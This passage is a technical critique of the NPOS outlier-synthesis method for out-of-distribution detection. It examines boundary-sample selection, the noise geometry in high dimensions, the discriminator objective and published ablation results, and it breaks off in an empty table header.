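Selecting the most remote members of a class tends to pick out mislabelled examples. If someone has labelled a picture of a dog as a cat, and the network still places it among the dogs, its embedding will have one of the largest k-NN distances in the cat queue. NPOS will then create outliers around it and train the network to treat that part of the dog cluster as unfamiliar.

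Suppose 9% of the labels in a queue of 600 are wrong. If the network embeds all 54 mislabelled images with their true classes, they could make up more than a quarter of the 200 boundary samples. With 40% wrong labels, they could fill all 200 places. The harm may be smaller late in training, when large networks tend to memorise wrong labels and may move such images into the cluster of the wrong class, but memorisation also distorts the features.

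Nearest-neighbour detectors get worse when the training labels are wrong. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, trained classifiers on versions of CIFAR-10 with real human labelling errors. The AUROC of the k-NN score fell from 93.63% with clean labels to 90.07% when 9% of the labels were wrong and 86.3% when 40% were wrong. They tested detectors applied to finished classifiers, so their result does not measure the effect on NPOS. That effect could well be larger, because NPOS uses the labels to decide which embeddings to compare, while the k-NN score ignores them after training.

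A large k makes errors in the data more likely to be selected. Gu and colleagues note that k/n has to exceed the share of anomalies in the data, since otherwise a tight clump of anomalies can look like a dense region. If k is half the size of the cat class, even 100 nearly identical dogs mislabelled as cats would still rank as far from the rest of the class. This helps when the aim is to find and remove bad data, but NPOS would use those bad data as starting points for outliers.

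Correctly labelled but unusual examples have the same problem. A LaPerm may lie far from most cats, and NPOS will then train the network to lower its confidence around it. Training the classifier on the picture, labelled as a cat, counteracts this, but that happens only once per pass through the data, while the embedding can serve as a starting point repeatedly as long as it stays in the queue. The likely result is more false alarms on rare members of known classes, which an average over all ID inputs would hardly show.

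A single value of k doesn't suit every class when some whole classes are rare, because 300 neighbours make up about 75% of a class of 400 but only 6% of a class of 5,000. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which uses class-conditional k-NN densities to find inputs that a network is likely to misclassify, sets k to a fixed fraction of each class's size. NPOS does much the same by using a fixed k with queues of equal length. However, if a class has only 50 images, a full queue of 600 holds each image about 12 times, so the 300 nearest neighbours may represent only about 25 different images.

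## Rejection sampling in theory and in the algorithm that runs

NPOS creates outliers by adding noise to boundary samples and filtering the results. Tao and colleagues present this as a form of rejection sampling, a standard way to draw from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. They first describe an ideal sampler and then the procedure NPOS uses in training, which produces a different distribution of outliers.

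### The ideal sampler

Rejection sampling uses a target density q and a proposal density g that is easy to draw from. Choose a number M so that q(v) ≤ M · g(v) everywhere, draw v from g, and keep it with probability q(v) / (M · g(v)). Kept points then appear at v at the rate

g(v) · q(v) / (M · g(v)) = q(v) / M

which is proportional to the target. On average, the sampler keeps one draw in M.

To make a proposal, the ideal sampler picks one of the n training embeddings at random and adds Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every coordinate. The density of such a draw is

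p̂_σ(v) = (1/n) · [sum over all i of N(v; h_i, σ²I)]

where N(v; h_i, σ²I) is the density at v of a round Gaussian centred on embedding h_i. This is a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump (the kernel) on every data point and averages the bumps. The draws come from it exactly, because picking an embedding selects a bump and adding noise draws from that bump. Chen, Genovese and Wasserman (2016), in *Density Level Sets*, study estimates of this kind and the level sets that they define.

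The target is the same density, cut off above β and rescaled:

Q(v) = p̂_σ(v) / Z_out if p̂_σ(v) ≤ β, and 0 otherwise

Z_out is the probability that a draw from p̂_σ lands where the density is at most β. The ratio of Q to p̂_σ is therefore 1/Z_out below the threshold and 0 above it. With M = 1/Z_out, the probability of keeping v is 1 or 0, so the rule becomes "keep v if p̂_σ(v) < β".

Suppose p̂_σ is a standard normal distribution and β cuts off 5% of it. The sampler keeps every draw beyond ±1.96, which is one draw in 20:

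| Distance from the centre | Share of kept points |
|---|---|
| 1.96 to 2.58 | 80% |
| 2.58 to 3.29 | 18% |
| more than 3.29 | 2% |

Most outliers lie close to the boundary, where they are most useful, because the target distribution keeps the shape of the density, which falls quickly in the tail.

The ideal sampler also handles the "crane" class, which has two clusters at −4 and +4. It keeps points on both sides of each cluster, so half of its outliers are on the sides that face the gap, where VOS put none. The noise blurs the clusters a little. Chen and colleagues stress that a kernel estimate is an estimate of a smoothed density, and Gaussian smoothing adds σ² to the variance. With σ² = 0.1, the standard deviation of each cluster grows from 0.5 to 0.59, which moves the 5% boundary from 0.98 to 1.16 from the cluster's centre. They argue that the details lost to smoothing are the hardest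 to estimate from data anyway.

### The procedure used in training

Tao and colleagues consider the ideal sampler too expensive, because most draws start in dense regions and get rejected. NPOS therefore does the following:

1. Start only from the boundary samples.
2. Around each of them, draw p candidates by adding Gaussian noise with variance σ².
3. Compute each candidate's k-NN distance to the embeddings of the class, and keep the candidate with the largest one.

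The argument that the ideal sampler takes too much computation is not convincing. With a 5% tail, it needs about 20 draws per outlier, while NPOS in its main experiment drew p = 1,000 candidates around each boundary sample. Testing a candidate takes about the same computation with either method, since both density estimates use its distances to the stored embeddings.

It is also unclear how many outliers are kept. Keeping one candidate per boundary sample would give 200 or 300 outliers per class at the published settings. The pseudocode, unlike the text, accepts "the outliers" with large k-NN distances around each boundary sample, which would give even more. But when Tao and colleagues re-ran VOS with the same number of outliers as NPOS, they kept six per class. The experiments must have included some further selection that the paper doesn't describe. If that selection also favours large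 k-NN distances, it moves the outliers further out.

### How the changes move the outliers

In one dimension, starting only from boundary samples does little harm. Suppose the embeddings have a variance of 0.9 and the noise has a variance of 0.1, so that p̂_σ is again close to a standard normal. A draw that the ideal sampler keeps at 2.2 typically started at about 1.98, give or take 0.3. Most of the ideal sampler's outliers therefore come from the edge of the data, so skipping the middle mainly reduces the number of draws needed. However, NPOS generates the same number of outliers from every boundary sample, regardless of how sparse its surroundings are.

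Replacing the threshold with the best of p candidates has a larger effect. In the same example, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. With p = 1,000, the largest noise value is typically about 3.2 standard deviations, or 1.0, so a boundary sample at 2.0 gives an outlier near 3.0. Only about 5% of the ideal sampler's points lie that far out. With p = 10, the outlier would be near 2.5. Increasing p in NPOS therefore moves the outliers outwards, whereas taking more draws from the ideal sampler doesn't change their distribution.

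NPOS also chooses the best of the p candidates around a boundary sample only relative to each other, so it keeps one even if they all lie inside the data. The threshold would reject them all. The candidates can all lie inside the data when the boundary sample is not at the edge.

Finally, NPOS uses one density estimate, a sum of Gaussians of fixed width, to propose candidates and another, based on k-NN distances, to choose among them. Wikipedia's *k-nearest neighbors algorithm* describes k-NN as a kernel density estimator with a flat kernel whose width varies from point to point. Even with a fixed cutoff on the k-NN distance, the sampler would draw from the Gaussian estimate restricted to places where the k-NN distance is large, which is not the tail of either estimate.

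When k is small and a class forms one compact cluster, the k-NN and Gaussian estimates mostly identify the same places as sparse. They differ greatly for the "crane" class with 420 birds around −4, 180 machines around +4 and k = 300. All the machines become boundary samples because their 300th nearest neighbours are birds. A candidate's k-NN distance therefore grows steadily as it moves right, away from the birds, and the best of 1,000 candidates is nearly always the one furthest to the right, about 1.0 from its starting point. The resulting outliers are centred on +5, with the same spread as the machines. Nearly half of them fall within the central 95% of the machine cluster, and almost none fall in the gap between the clusters. The Gaussian estimate would have rejected most of those inside the machine cluster.

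### The noise in 512 dimensions

In many dimensions, the size of the noise matters much more than the rule for choosing among candidates. Tao and colleagues list σ² = 0.1 for all their networks trained from scratch. The CIFAR networks have 512-dimensional embeddings, so the squared length of the noise is about 512 × 0.1 = 51.2. Its length is therefore about 7.2, with a standard deviation of only 0.2. The component of the noise along any one direction is typically 0.3, so the noise is almost perpendicular to the embedding. If the embedding has length 1, the angle between it and the outlier is about arctan(7.2) = 82°.

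Tao and colleagues do not give these lengths and angles, but they follow from the printed settings by elementary geometry. The table includes every variance that they tried:

| σ² | Typical length of the noise | Angle between outlier and a starting point of length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.3 | 66° |
| 0.1 | 7.2 | 82° |
| 0.5 | 16.0 | 86° |
| 1 | 22.6 | 87° |
| 10 | 71.6 | 89° |

The row for 0.01 also shows what happens if 0.1 is the standard deviation of the noise instead of its variance. In both the paper's formula and its list of settings, 0.1 is the variance. But the two are easy to confuse in code, because programs usually generate Gaussian noise by multiplying standard normal samples by the standard deviation. *OVOR* (Huang, Chen and Hsu, 2024), a later application of NPOS, gives the covariance as σ²I in its text and as σI in its pseudocode. The two are equal in its main experiment,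 where σ is 1.

The angles also depend on the length of the embedding, which the paper treats inconsistently. It measures k-NN distances between embeddings normalised to length 1, but its formula centres the noise on h(x), the embedding before normalisation. If h(x) had length 12, the angle for σ² = 0.1 would be only 31°.

With starting points of length 1 and σ² = 0.1, an outlier is nearly as far from its own class as from every other. It is about 7.2 from its starting point and at most about 7.4 from an embedding on the opposite side of the unit sphere. Starting at the edge of a class instead of its middle also makes very little difference. With a standard deviation of 0.1 instead, these distances are 2.3 and 3.0, and the outlier is still clearly in the neighbourhood of one class.

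The filter cannot bring the outliers closer. If it compares unnormalised candidates, it mostly picks the longest noise vector. The average noise length is 7.2 overall, 7.6 for the 5% of draws with the lowest density, which the ideal sampler would keep, and 7.9 for the longest of 1,000. The ideal and practical rules gave very different results in one dimension, but here their average noise lengths differ by only about 4%. If the filter normalises the candidates first, only their direction matters. For a compact class, the best of 1,000 candidates is then at about 90° to the class instead of 82°.

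A kernel density estimate would normally use much less noise. Chen and colleagues call choosing its width, σ, a constant challenge and mainly use Silverman's rule of thumb, which sets σ in proportion to the spread of the data. For 600 embeddings of length 1 in 512 dimensions, the rule gives a σ of at most 0.043, and the noise would have a length of at most about 1. The published σ² = 0.1 corresponds to a σ of 0.32, at least seven times as wide. This value may work well for making outliers, but it makes p̂_σ a poor estimate of where the embeddings lie.

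### Whether the threshold still means anything

The mismatch also affects β, which Tao and colleagues define so that 5% of the ID data falls below the threshold. Whether "ID data" means the training embeddings or draws from p̂_σ makes a large difference in 512 dimensions, though hardly any in one.

Each training embedding lies at the peak of its own Gaussian bump, so p̂_σ is at least 1/n of the peak height there. A typical draw is √512 · σ from its starting point, where the bump has fallen to e^(−256), or about 10^(−111), of its peak. The other embeddings are hardly any closer. Let b be another embedding at distance D from the starting point, and let t be the component of the noise in the direction of b. The squared distance from the draw to b is

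|noise|² − 2Dt + D²

which is never less than |noise|² − t². Since |noise|² is about 512σ² and t is rarely more than 5σ, the draw is at least about 97% of the noise length away from b. This holds for any σ and for embeddings of any length.

Draws from p̂_σ almost always land where p̂_σ is lower than it is at the training embeddings. If β is the value that 5% of the training embeddings fall below, the ideal sampler accepts practically every draw. If β is instead the value that 5% of the draws fall below, the sampler rejects 19 in 20, but no training embedding lies below β.

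The rejection-sampling account is therefore correct as mathematics, and it explains why one might add noise to embeddings and discard the results in dense places. It does not describe the distribution of NPOS's outliers. NPOS has no β, does not keep candidates with the probabilities that the target requires, and would not approach the target with more candidates. It is better described as adding noise to remote embeddings and keeping the most remote results. That may still be a useful way to make outliers, but its success has to be shown by experiment, because the theory of rejection sampling does not guarantee it. (Another way to draw from a chosen distribution is a Markov chain, which Li and Zhang later used.)

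### Experiments on the noise and the number of candidates

Tao and colleagues tried the five variances in the table above on ImageNet-100. Detection changed little across moderate values but got worse when the variance was too large. Their explanation is that outliers sampled with a very large variance may overlap severely with the ID data.

In one dimension this is plausible. With σ² = 10, the noise has a standard deviation of 3.2, so a candidate that starts at the bird cluster can easily land among the machines at +4 or in another class, where the class-conditional filter would not reject it.

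The explanation is almost certainly wrong in 512 dimensions. An outlier is at least about 97% of the noise length away from each embedding, by the bound above. This minimum distance is about 70 when σ² = 10, and it grows with σ. Overlap is more likely when the noise is small compared with the distances between embeddings of the same class, because an outlier can then lie closer to the data than the data points lie to one another. Detection more likely gets worse because the outliers are too far away, so the network can separate them from the ID data without learning where the data end, as with older methods that drew outliers uniformly from the whole space.

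NPOS's performance changes little between σ² = 0.01 and σ² = 1, even though the length of the noise grows tenfold, from 2.3 to 22.6. This suggests that NPOS doesn't need outliers right at the edge of the data. Huang and colleagues likewise found that σ had almost no effect in their application, where accuracy stayed between 75.57% and 75.61% as σ went from 0.1 to 2.

The number of candidates had a much larger effect in Tao and colleagues' experiments:

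| Candidates per boundary sample (p) | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 19.26% | 96.25% |
| 800 | 10.75% | 97.96% |
| 1,000 | 5.76% | 98.74% |
| 1,200 | 8.72% | 98.28% |
| 1,400 | 10.59% | 98.12% |

With p = 600, NPOS was no better than VOS, which had an FPR95 of 19.16% in the same paper. Tao and colleagues say only that a reasonably large p gives a meaningful set of candidates to choose from. That could explain poor results for very small p, but not the 13.5-point drop in FPR95 between 600 and 1,000 or the rise afterwards.

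The geometry makes these results even harder to explain. With σ² = 0.1, the longest of 600 noise vectors typically has a length of 7.85, and the longest of 1,400 typically has a length of 7.91. Since the method tolerates a tenfold change in the length of the noise, a difference of less than 1% should not matter. If the filter uses directions instead, the angles also change by less than a degree. Chance is a poor explanation too, because the standard deviation over five runs of the main version was only 0.8 points. Perhaps p affects something else in the program, such as how many outliers each boundary sample contributes, or perhaps some settings make training less stable than the main one. The experiment has no run with p = 1, which would show whether the filter helps at all.

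### Outliers inside the training data

Huang and colleagues used NPOS for class-incremental learning, in which a model learns new classes in a series of tasks without keeping the earlier data. The model never trains on classes from different tasks together, so the classifier for one task can be overconfident about inputs from another. Their method trains each task's classifier to give synthesised outliers high energy, the score VOS also uses. They tested it on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, with the classes split into ten tasks of 20.

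Their version of NPOS differs from the original. For each task, it adds one set of 600 noise vectors to each of 200 boundary samples, which makes 120,000 candidates, and keeps the 3,200 with the largest k-NN distances overall. A boundary sample can therefore contribute many outliers or none. If the length of the noise largely determines the ranking, the result is roughly the same 16 longest noise vectors added to every boundary sample. Keeping more candidates eventually reduced accuracy, from 75.58% with 3,600 outliers to 74.60% with 4,000.

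Huang and colleagues warn that NPOS can return points that lie within the training data, and they use this to explain why the choice of loss function mattered so much. They do not say how often it happens. The training penalises outliers whose energy is below −3 and ID examples whose energy is above −24. If the classifier treats an outlier as ID data and gives it an energy of −24, the outlier is 21 below its threshold. A squared loss makes the penalty 21² = 441, about 110 times the penalty for an outlier that misses by 2, so a few misplaced outliers can dominate the training.

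Their remedy is the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. With their setting, an error of 21 gives a loss of 20.5 and an error of 2 gives a loss of 1.5, a ratio of only about 14. Average accuracy was 73.34% without outliers, 73.75% with outliers and the squared loss, and 75.61% with outliers and the Huber loss, so the squared loss removed most of the benefit of adding outliers. The Huber loss limits the damage from misplaced outliers but leaves them in the training set, where they still push the classifier in the wrong direction. An absolute threshold like β could have removed some of them.

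An outlier can be far from all the data and still produce logits like those of ID data. The warning can therefore hold even though noise with σ = 1 has a length of about 28 in these 768-dimensional embeddings. In a linear classifier, each logit is the dot product of the embedding with a weight vector, plus a constant. Adding noise changes the logit by a random amount with standard deviation σ times the length of the weight vector. With weight vectors of length 1, each logit changes by only about 1, because most of the noise lies in directions that don't affect the logits. The outlier then has almost the same energy as its starting point. This could account for the extreme energies that Huang and colleagues describe, even if no outlier is close to a training embedding.

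### Gaussian noise and the claim of no distributional assumption

Tao and colleagues say that NPOS makes no distributional assumption about the ID embeddings. Its use of Gaussian noise is consistent with this. VOS fits a single Gaussian to each class, but a kernel estimate can approximate any smooth density if the data are plentiful and the kernels are narrow enough. The Gaussian then serves only to smooth the estimate, and another kernel would work nearly as well.

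With a few hundred embeddings per class and wide Gaussian kernels, however, the shape of the noise largely determines the shape of the outlier distribution. The boundary samples still depend on the data, but the outliers form a nearly spherical shell around them, with a radius that depends on σ. NPOS therefore avoids an assumption about the ID data but, through its choice of noise, makes a strong assumption about where outliers should be.

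This assumption is cruder than the one in VOS in that the noise has the same variance in every direction, whereas the covariance matrix in VOS reflects how the embeddings spread. If the embeddings vary in only 20 of the 512 directions, about 96% of the squared length of the noise falls in the other 492, where the ID data have no spread. A network could then learn to recognise the outliers from activity in those 492 directions alone. That would help it detect OOD inputs that also produce such activity, but not an unfamiliar animal whose embedding lies in the same 20 directions as those of the cats and dogs.

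## Training a conservative boundary between data and outliers

NPOS trains the network to classify inputs and to separate ID embeddings from synthesised outliers at the same time. It aims for a conservative decision boundary, meaning one close around the ID data. Outliers far from the ID data leave a wide gap in which the boundary could fall, so the result also depends on how the encoder, which turns inputs into embeddings, responds to this training.

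### The joint objective

Training minimises

R_closed + α · R_open

R_closed is the classification loss, which pulls each embedding towards its class prototype. R_open separates ID data from outliers, and α sets its weight, usually 0.1. To compute R_open, a small network φ takes an embedding and returns one number, which should be high for ID data and low for outliers:

R_open = average over outliers v of [ log(1 + exp φ(v)) ] + average over ID examples x of [ log(1 + exp(−φ(h(x)))) ]

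This is binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for two classes. The loss for an ID example is 0.05 if φ is 3 and 3.05 if φ is −3, and these values are reversed for an outlier.

VOS uses almost the same loss with the sign reversed, but its φ takes as input the energy, a single number computed from the logits. An outlier in VOS therefore also trains the layer that produces the logits. In NPOS, φ takes the embedding directly as input and shares no weights with the classifier. It has one hidden layer of 16 ReLU units, or about 8,200 weights for a 512-dimensional embedding. Tao and colleagues score test inputs by their similarity to the prototypes, without using φ, so R_open can improve detection only by changing the embeddings.

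### Where the gradient goes

For an ID embedding h, the gradient of its term in R_open is

−s(−φ(h)) · ∇φ(h)

where s(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), as in VOS. Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes h in the direction in which φ rises fastest. The factor s(−φ(h)) is 0.05 when φ is 3 and 0.95 when φ is −3. For the same slope of φ, an ID embedding among the outliers gets a push about 20 times as strong as one that φ already places safely inside.

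The outliers probably have no direct effect on the encoder. An outlier is a stored embedding plus noise, and programs normally store embeddings from earlier steps as plain numbers, through which no gradient flows. In that case, the outlier term trains only φ. As φ learns low values where the outliers lie, training the encoder moves nearby ID embeddings towards higher φ, and the next outliers start from the new edge. If this works as intended, the embeddings at the edge of each class move inwards. In the main experiment, R_open can change only φ and the last two blocks of CLIP's image network, because Tao and colleagues freeze everything before those blocks.

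φ has only 16 hidden units, so it uses only 16 weighted sums of the embedding's coordinates. With the published noise variance of 0.1, an outlier is about 7.2 from its starting point in 512 dimensions, but the noise has a length of only about 1.3 in any 16 perpendicular directions. The outliers are therefore much closer to the data in the directions φ uses than in the full space. At each step, the gradient that φ passes back to an embedding also lies within the 16-dimensional space spanned by the hidden units' weights.

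Training may also lower R_open more easily by lengthening embeddings than by making classes compact. R_closed depends only on an embedding's direction, so length does not affect it. If φ receives embeddings before normalisation, as the printed formula implies, the encoder can make them longer while the noise stays the same size. The outliers would then be easier to recognise, but similarities to the prototypes would not change, so the detector would not improve.

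The training set contains no OOD inputs, so any change in where the encoder puts them is a side effect. An experiment with real outliers shows how variable such side effects can be. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a classifier and an ID-versus-outlier discriminator on a shared encoder. The outliers were photographs from OpenImages, and the classifier's own loss never used them. They then measured FPR95 on several OOD test sets, using either the classifier's confidence or the discriminator's output as the score:

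| ID data | Confidence, trained alone | Confidence, shared encoder | Discriminator, shared encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 53.01% | 29.34% | 19.56% |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.57% | 67.23% | 31.86% |

On CIFAR-10, sharing the encoder greatly improved the classifier's confidence as a score. On CIFAR-100 it made almost no difference on average, and FPR95 for images of uniform noise rose from 22.60% to 97.70%. Nearly all the benefit on CIFAR-100 was in the discriminator, which corresponds to φ. The outlier photographs also went through the encoder and so trained it directly, as NPOS's outliers probably do not. Tao and colleagues still report large gains without φ, so the side effect must have been favourable in their experiments.

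### What φ learns

Let p_in(v) be the density of ID embeddings at v and q(v) the density of outliers. At each v, the best φ minimises

p_in(v) · log(1 + exp(−φ)) + q(v) · log(1 + exp φ)

Setting the derivative with respect to φ to zero gives

−p_in(v) · s(−φ) + q(v) · s(φ) = 0

Since s(φ)/s(−φ) = exp φ, the solution is

φ(v) = log[ p_in(v) / q(v) ]

The best φ is the logarithm of a density ratio, and it changes sign where ID data and outliers are equally common. Bitterwolf and colleagues derive this result for training outliers in general. If the two terms of the loss have different weights, φ shifts by a constant, which moves the boundary but does not change how points are ranked. The result describes an ideal discriminator with unlimited data, so a φ with 16 hidden units will only approximate it.

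Suppose the ID data follow a standard normal distribution and the ideal sampler draws outliers from the outer 5% of that distribution. Beyond ±1.96, the outlier density is 20 times the ID density, because all the outliers but only a twentieth of the ID data lie there. The best φ is therefore −log 20, or about −3.0, everywhere in the tails. Between −1.96 and 1.96 there are no outliers, so the best φ is infinite. The boundary falls exactly at ±1.96, and 5% of the ID data lie outside it.

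Training also pushes these 5% of examples hardest. The factor s(−φ) is 0.95 at φ = −3 and practically zero inside the boundary. The ideal φ is flat in the tails and jumps at the boundary, so it would give no usable slope, but a real network replaces the jump with a gradual rise that can pull the outlying examples in.

Tao and colleagues' theoretical argument differs slightly from their loss. The argument compares outliers only with ID data above the density threshold β, so the two groups never overlap, and the boundary is the level set whatever their proportions. The loss averages over all ID data, including the tail. In this example, the boundary still stays at ±1.96 as long as the outliers have more than a twentieth of the weight of the ID data.

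The boundary moves when the outliers are not ideal. With many candidates per boundary sample, NPOS's outliers in one dimension end up near ±3. If the starting points are not at the edge, they may end up inside the data. The table shows the consequences, with each group of outliers modelled as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3:

| Outliers | Distances from the centre at which φ is negative | ID data with negative φ |
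|---|---|---|
| Ideal 5% tails | above 1.96 | 5% |
| Around ±3 | 2.26 to about 4.3 | 2.4% |
| Around ±1.5 | 1.06 to 2.24 | 26% |

Outliers around ±1.5 overlap heavily with the data, and φ classifies a quarter of the genuine examples as outliers. φ also becomes positive again beyond 2.24, so it would classify a point at 3 as ID but a point at 1.5 as an outlier.

Outliers around ±3 put the boundary in a sensible place, but the formula makes φ positive again beyond about 4.3, because the outliers' density falls faster than the data's. In practice, training includes almost no points of either kind there, with fewer than one ID example in 50,000 lying that far out. The formula therefore has no influence on training in that region, and φ takes whatever value the network extrapolates. Like the logits discussed earlier, φ may rise without limit far from the data.

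In 512 dimensions, almost the whole space is unconstrained. If the embeddings have length 1 and the noise has length 7.2, the region between the data and the outliers is also empty, so the network can put the boundary at many different distances with almost the same loss. The loss requires φ to separate the two groups, but it doesn't require the boundary to be close to the data or to enclose them.

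*Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two-dimensional toy data. An ordinary two-class network separated the data from the training outliers but generalised badly to other anomalies. A second network mapped each input to a vector z and gave it the ID probability exp(−|z|²), which is high only near the origin. This network learned a compact region around the normal data. In non-parametric outlier synthesis, φ is an ordinary two-class network, so a conservative boundary depends on having outliers on every side of the data.

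### Finding level sets by classification

Uniform noise puts outliers on every side by construction. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, proved that one can find a density level set by training a classifier to separate the data from points drawn from a known reference distribution. Let h̃(x) be the density of the data relative to the reference, which is the ratio of the two densities. If the data have weight s₀ and the reference points 1 − s₀, the probability that a point at x is real data is

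s₀ · h̃(x) / (s₀ · h̃(x) + 1 − s₀)

This probability exceeds one half exactly when h̃(x) > (1 − s₀)/s₀. The weights therefore set the level, and the classifier estimates the corresponding set. Steinwart and colleagues also proved that the classification error approaches its minimum exactly when the estimated set approaches the true one. We can therefore judge the estimate by its error on held-out data and fresh reference points, without knowing the true set.

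If the data follow a standard normal distribution and the reference points are uniform between −10 and 10, the reference density is 0.05. With equal weights, the boundary lies where the data density is also 0.05, at ±2.04. Weighting the reference points 1.17 times as heavily as the data moves it to ±1.96. The ideal φ with equal weights is log p_in(v) + 3.0, so it keeps falling as v moves away from 0 and reaches −5.9 at v = 4. Training with uniform noise therefore recovers the entire density, whereas training with ideal tail outliers shows only which side of the boundary a point is on.

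The method works well when there are few dimensions. Steinwart and colleagues tested it on 16 months of network traffic from one computer. Each hour of traffic was described by 12 features, and training used 10,000 uniform points. A support vector machine trained this way did about as well as a mixture of Gaussians at nearly every level, and much better than a single Gaussian.

In many dimensions, where uniform outliers rarely land near the data, Ruff and colleagues call this approach "particularly ineffective and inefficient". A theorem in Zhou, Lau and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Detect Cyber Attacks*, indicates how slow the convergence can be. For a suitable ReLU network in d dimensions, it bounds the error beyond the unavoidable minimum. If the density is moderately smooth and few points are nearly ambiguous, with both of the theorem's exponents for these conditions set to 1, the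 bound shrinks roughly like

N^(−2/(d + 3))

where N is the number of real examples or the number of synthetic anomalies, whichever is smaller. Halving the bound takes 4 times as many points in one dimension, about 180 times as many in 12 dimensions and about 10^77 times as many in 512. No method can guarantee a substantially better rate without further assumptions.

Real data are often easier than the worst case. Zhou and colleagues trained a neural network on normal network traffic with 119 features and an equal number of synthetic anomalies drawn uniformly. It detected attacks that probe a network for weaknesses with an average precision of 0.937, the best result among the methods they compared. Guessing gives 0.197, and a perfect score is 1. Adding more synthetic anomalies did not help, and average precision fell to 0.733 when there were 30 times as many as real examples.

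Their network also became too specialised. As the training set grew, its accuracy levelled off on the uniform anomalies but fell on real examples of two of the four attack types. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to recognise realistic data, which includes real attacks. They moved the threshold until it rejected 5% of normal validation data, after which accuracy no longer fell. NPOS sets its test threshold in the same way, so exactly where φ changes sign matters less than how well the final score ranks inputs.

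Tao and colleagues place outliers near the edge of the data to avoid filling the whole space, but they lose the guarantee that comes with a known reference distribution. Steinwart and colleagues warn that the justification for their own method applies only to the sampling plan they use, and that other plans "may actually lead to bad learning performance". They also stress that the reference distribution and the threshold together define what counts as an anomaly. In NPOS, the variance of the noise is part of that definition. The distribution of outliers also changes during training, because the outliers are generated from embeddings that R_open changes.

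### When real OOD data differ from the outliers

Even a perfect φ is optimal only for the outliers in its training set. Steinwart and colleagues point out that a detector may find its chosen level set almost exactly and still be poor at identifying the anomalies of interest.

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, put a bound on this gap for outlier exposure. With high probability, the combined loss on ID data and real OOD data is at most

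(lowest combined loss achievable with the training outliers) + α · L · W + (terms that shrink with more data)

W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the training outliers would have to move to match the distribution of the real OOD data. L limits how fast the outlier loss can change as a point moves. More training data shrinks only the last terms, so it cannot compensate for training outliers that are far from the real OOD data.

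To reduce the gap, Wang and colleagues train on the worst distribution of outliers within a radius r of the original one. The term W in the bound then becomes W − r, or zero if r is larger than W, but the first term grows because the outliers are harder. In practice, they start from the embeddings of real outlier images and shift each embedding in ten small steps that increase the network's loss, with a penalty on the size of the shift. Compared with ordinary outlier exposure, this lowered the average FPR95 from 43.14% to 29.68% on CIFAR-100 and from 4.67% to 2.68% on CIFAR-10.

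NPOS instead keeps the candidates furthest from the ID data, regardless of how hard they are for φ to classify, and the furthest candidates are probably among the easiest. The published noise variance can also make W very large. If φ receives embeddings of length 1, a typical outlier has a length of about 7.2, so it is at least 6.2 from every possible embedding, including those of real OOD inputs. Embeddings of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so every real OOD embedding is closer to all the ID data than to a typical outlier. A φ that separates the training points perfectly may therefore accept every real OOD embedding as ID.

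This bound makes it hard to attribute NPOS's success to a boundary learned by φ between ID and OOD data. It doesn't prove that NPOS will fail, because it is only an upper limit and detection depends on the reshaped embeddings. The argument is also weaker if the embeddings are much longer than 1.

Real images can be useful outliers even when they differ from the test data. Ruff and colleagues trained an ordinary two-class network to separate one ImageNet class from random images of classes absent from the test. With only 64 such images, the network beat the best earlier method's AUROC of 85.7%. With the full outlier set it reached 97.7%, slightly above the 97.3% of the network with the compact region. Performance dropped quickly when they blurred the outliers, which suggests that fine detail made the images so informative. NPOS's synthesised embeddings contain no image detail and have not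 passed through the encoder, so this result gives little reason to expect them to be as useful.

### How strongly and how early to regularise

Tao and colleagues varied the weight α on ImageNet-100, using the pre-trained CLIP network. With α = 0.01, detection was close to that of a model trained with R_closed alone. Detection was much better with α = 0.1, but got worse again when α was too large. VOS also performed very poorly when its weight was too large.

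Reducing α tenfold in the sweep both weakens the push on the encoder tenfold and makes φ learn ten times more slowly, because only R_open trains φ and Tao and colleagues use plain gradient descent. φ already has a low learning rate, 0.01 against 0.1 for the classification part, so at α = 0.01 it may not have learned enough in ten epochs (passes through the training data) to provide a useful gradient. A higher learning rate for φ could separate the two effects, but Tao and colleagues do not report such a test.

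The time at which R_open enters has a large effect. In the main experiment, NPOS trains for 20 epochs and adds R_open after ten. Tao and colleagues tried other starting points:

| R_open starts at epoch | Epochs with outliers | FPR95 | AUROC | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 9.36% | 98.03% | 94.06% |
| 5 | 15 | 5.79% | 98.61% | 94.21% |
| 10 | 10 | 5.76% | 98.74% | 94.76% |
| 15 | 5 | 16.21% | 97.34% | 94.39% |
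| 20 | 0 | 32.68% | 94.62% | 94.16% |

Starting at epoch 20 of a 20-epoch run apparently means that the model never trained on outliers. If so, the last row is the best available evidence that R_open is useful, because every row uses the same network, the same classification loss and the same score at test time. FPR95 falls from 32.68% without outliers to 5.76% with ten epochs of them, a difference far larger than the variation between runs.

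The result for epoch 15 may be poor because of the late start itself or because only five epochs of training with outliers remain, which may be too few for φ to learn and for the encoder to respond. Testing whether timing itself matters would require fixing the number of epochs with outliers and varying only the number before them.

Training with outliers from the start was slightly worse than introducing them at epoch 5 or 10. Tao and colleagues suggest that the representations are not yet well formed early in training. That is plausible for a network trained from scratch, where they wait until epoch 200 of 500, but less convincing here because CLIP already classified 89.32% of the ImageNet-100 test images correctly before any fine-tuning. Starting immediately was also only about two points worse than the main version's average over five runs.

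### Accuracy, calibration and shifted data

Adding R_open could harm the classifier, since it moves embeddings for reasons unrelated to telling classes apart. Tao and colleagues found hardly any loss of accuracy. They also measured calibration, which describes how well confidence matches accuracy. The expected calibration error groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between the confidence and the accuracy of each group, so lower is better:

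| ID data and network | Accuracy, plain classifier | Accuracy, NPOS | Calibration error, plain classifier | Calibration error, NPOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
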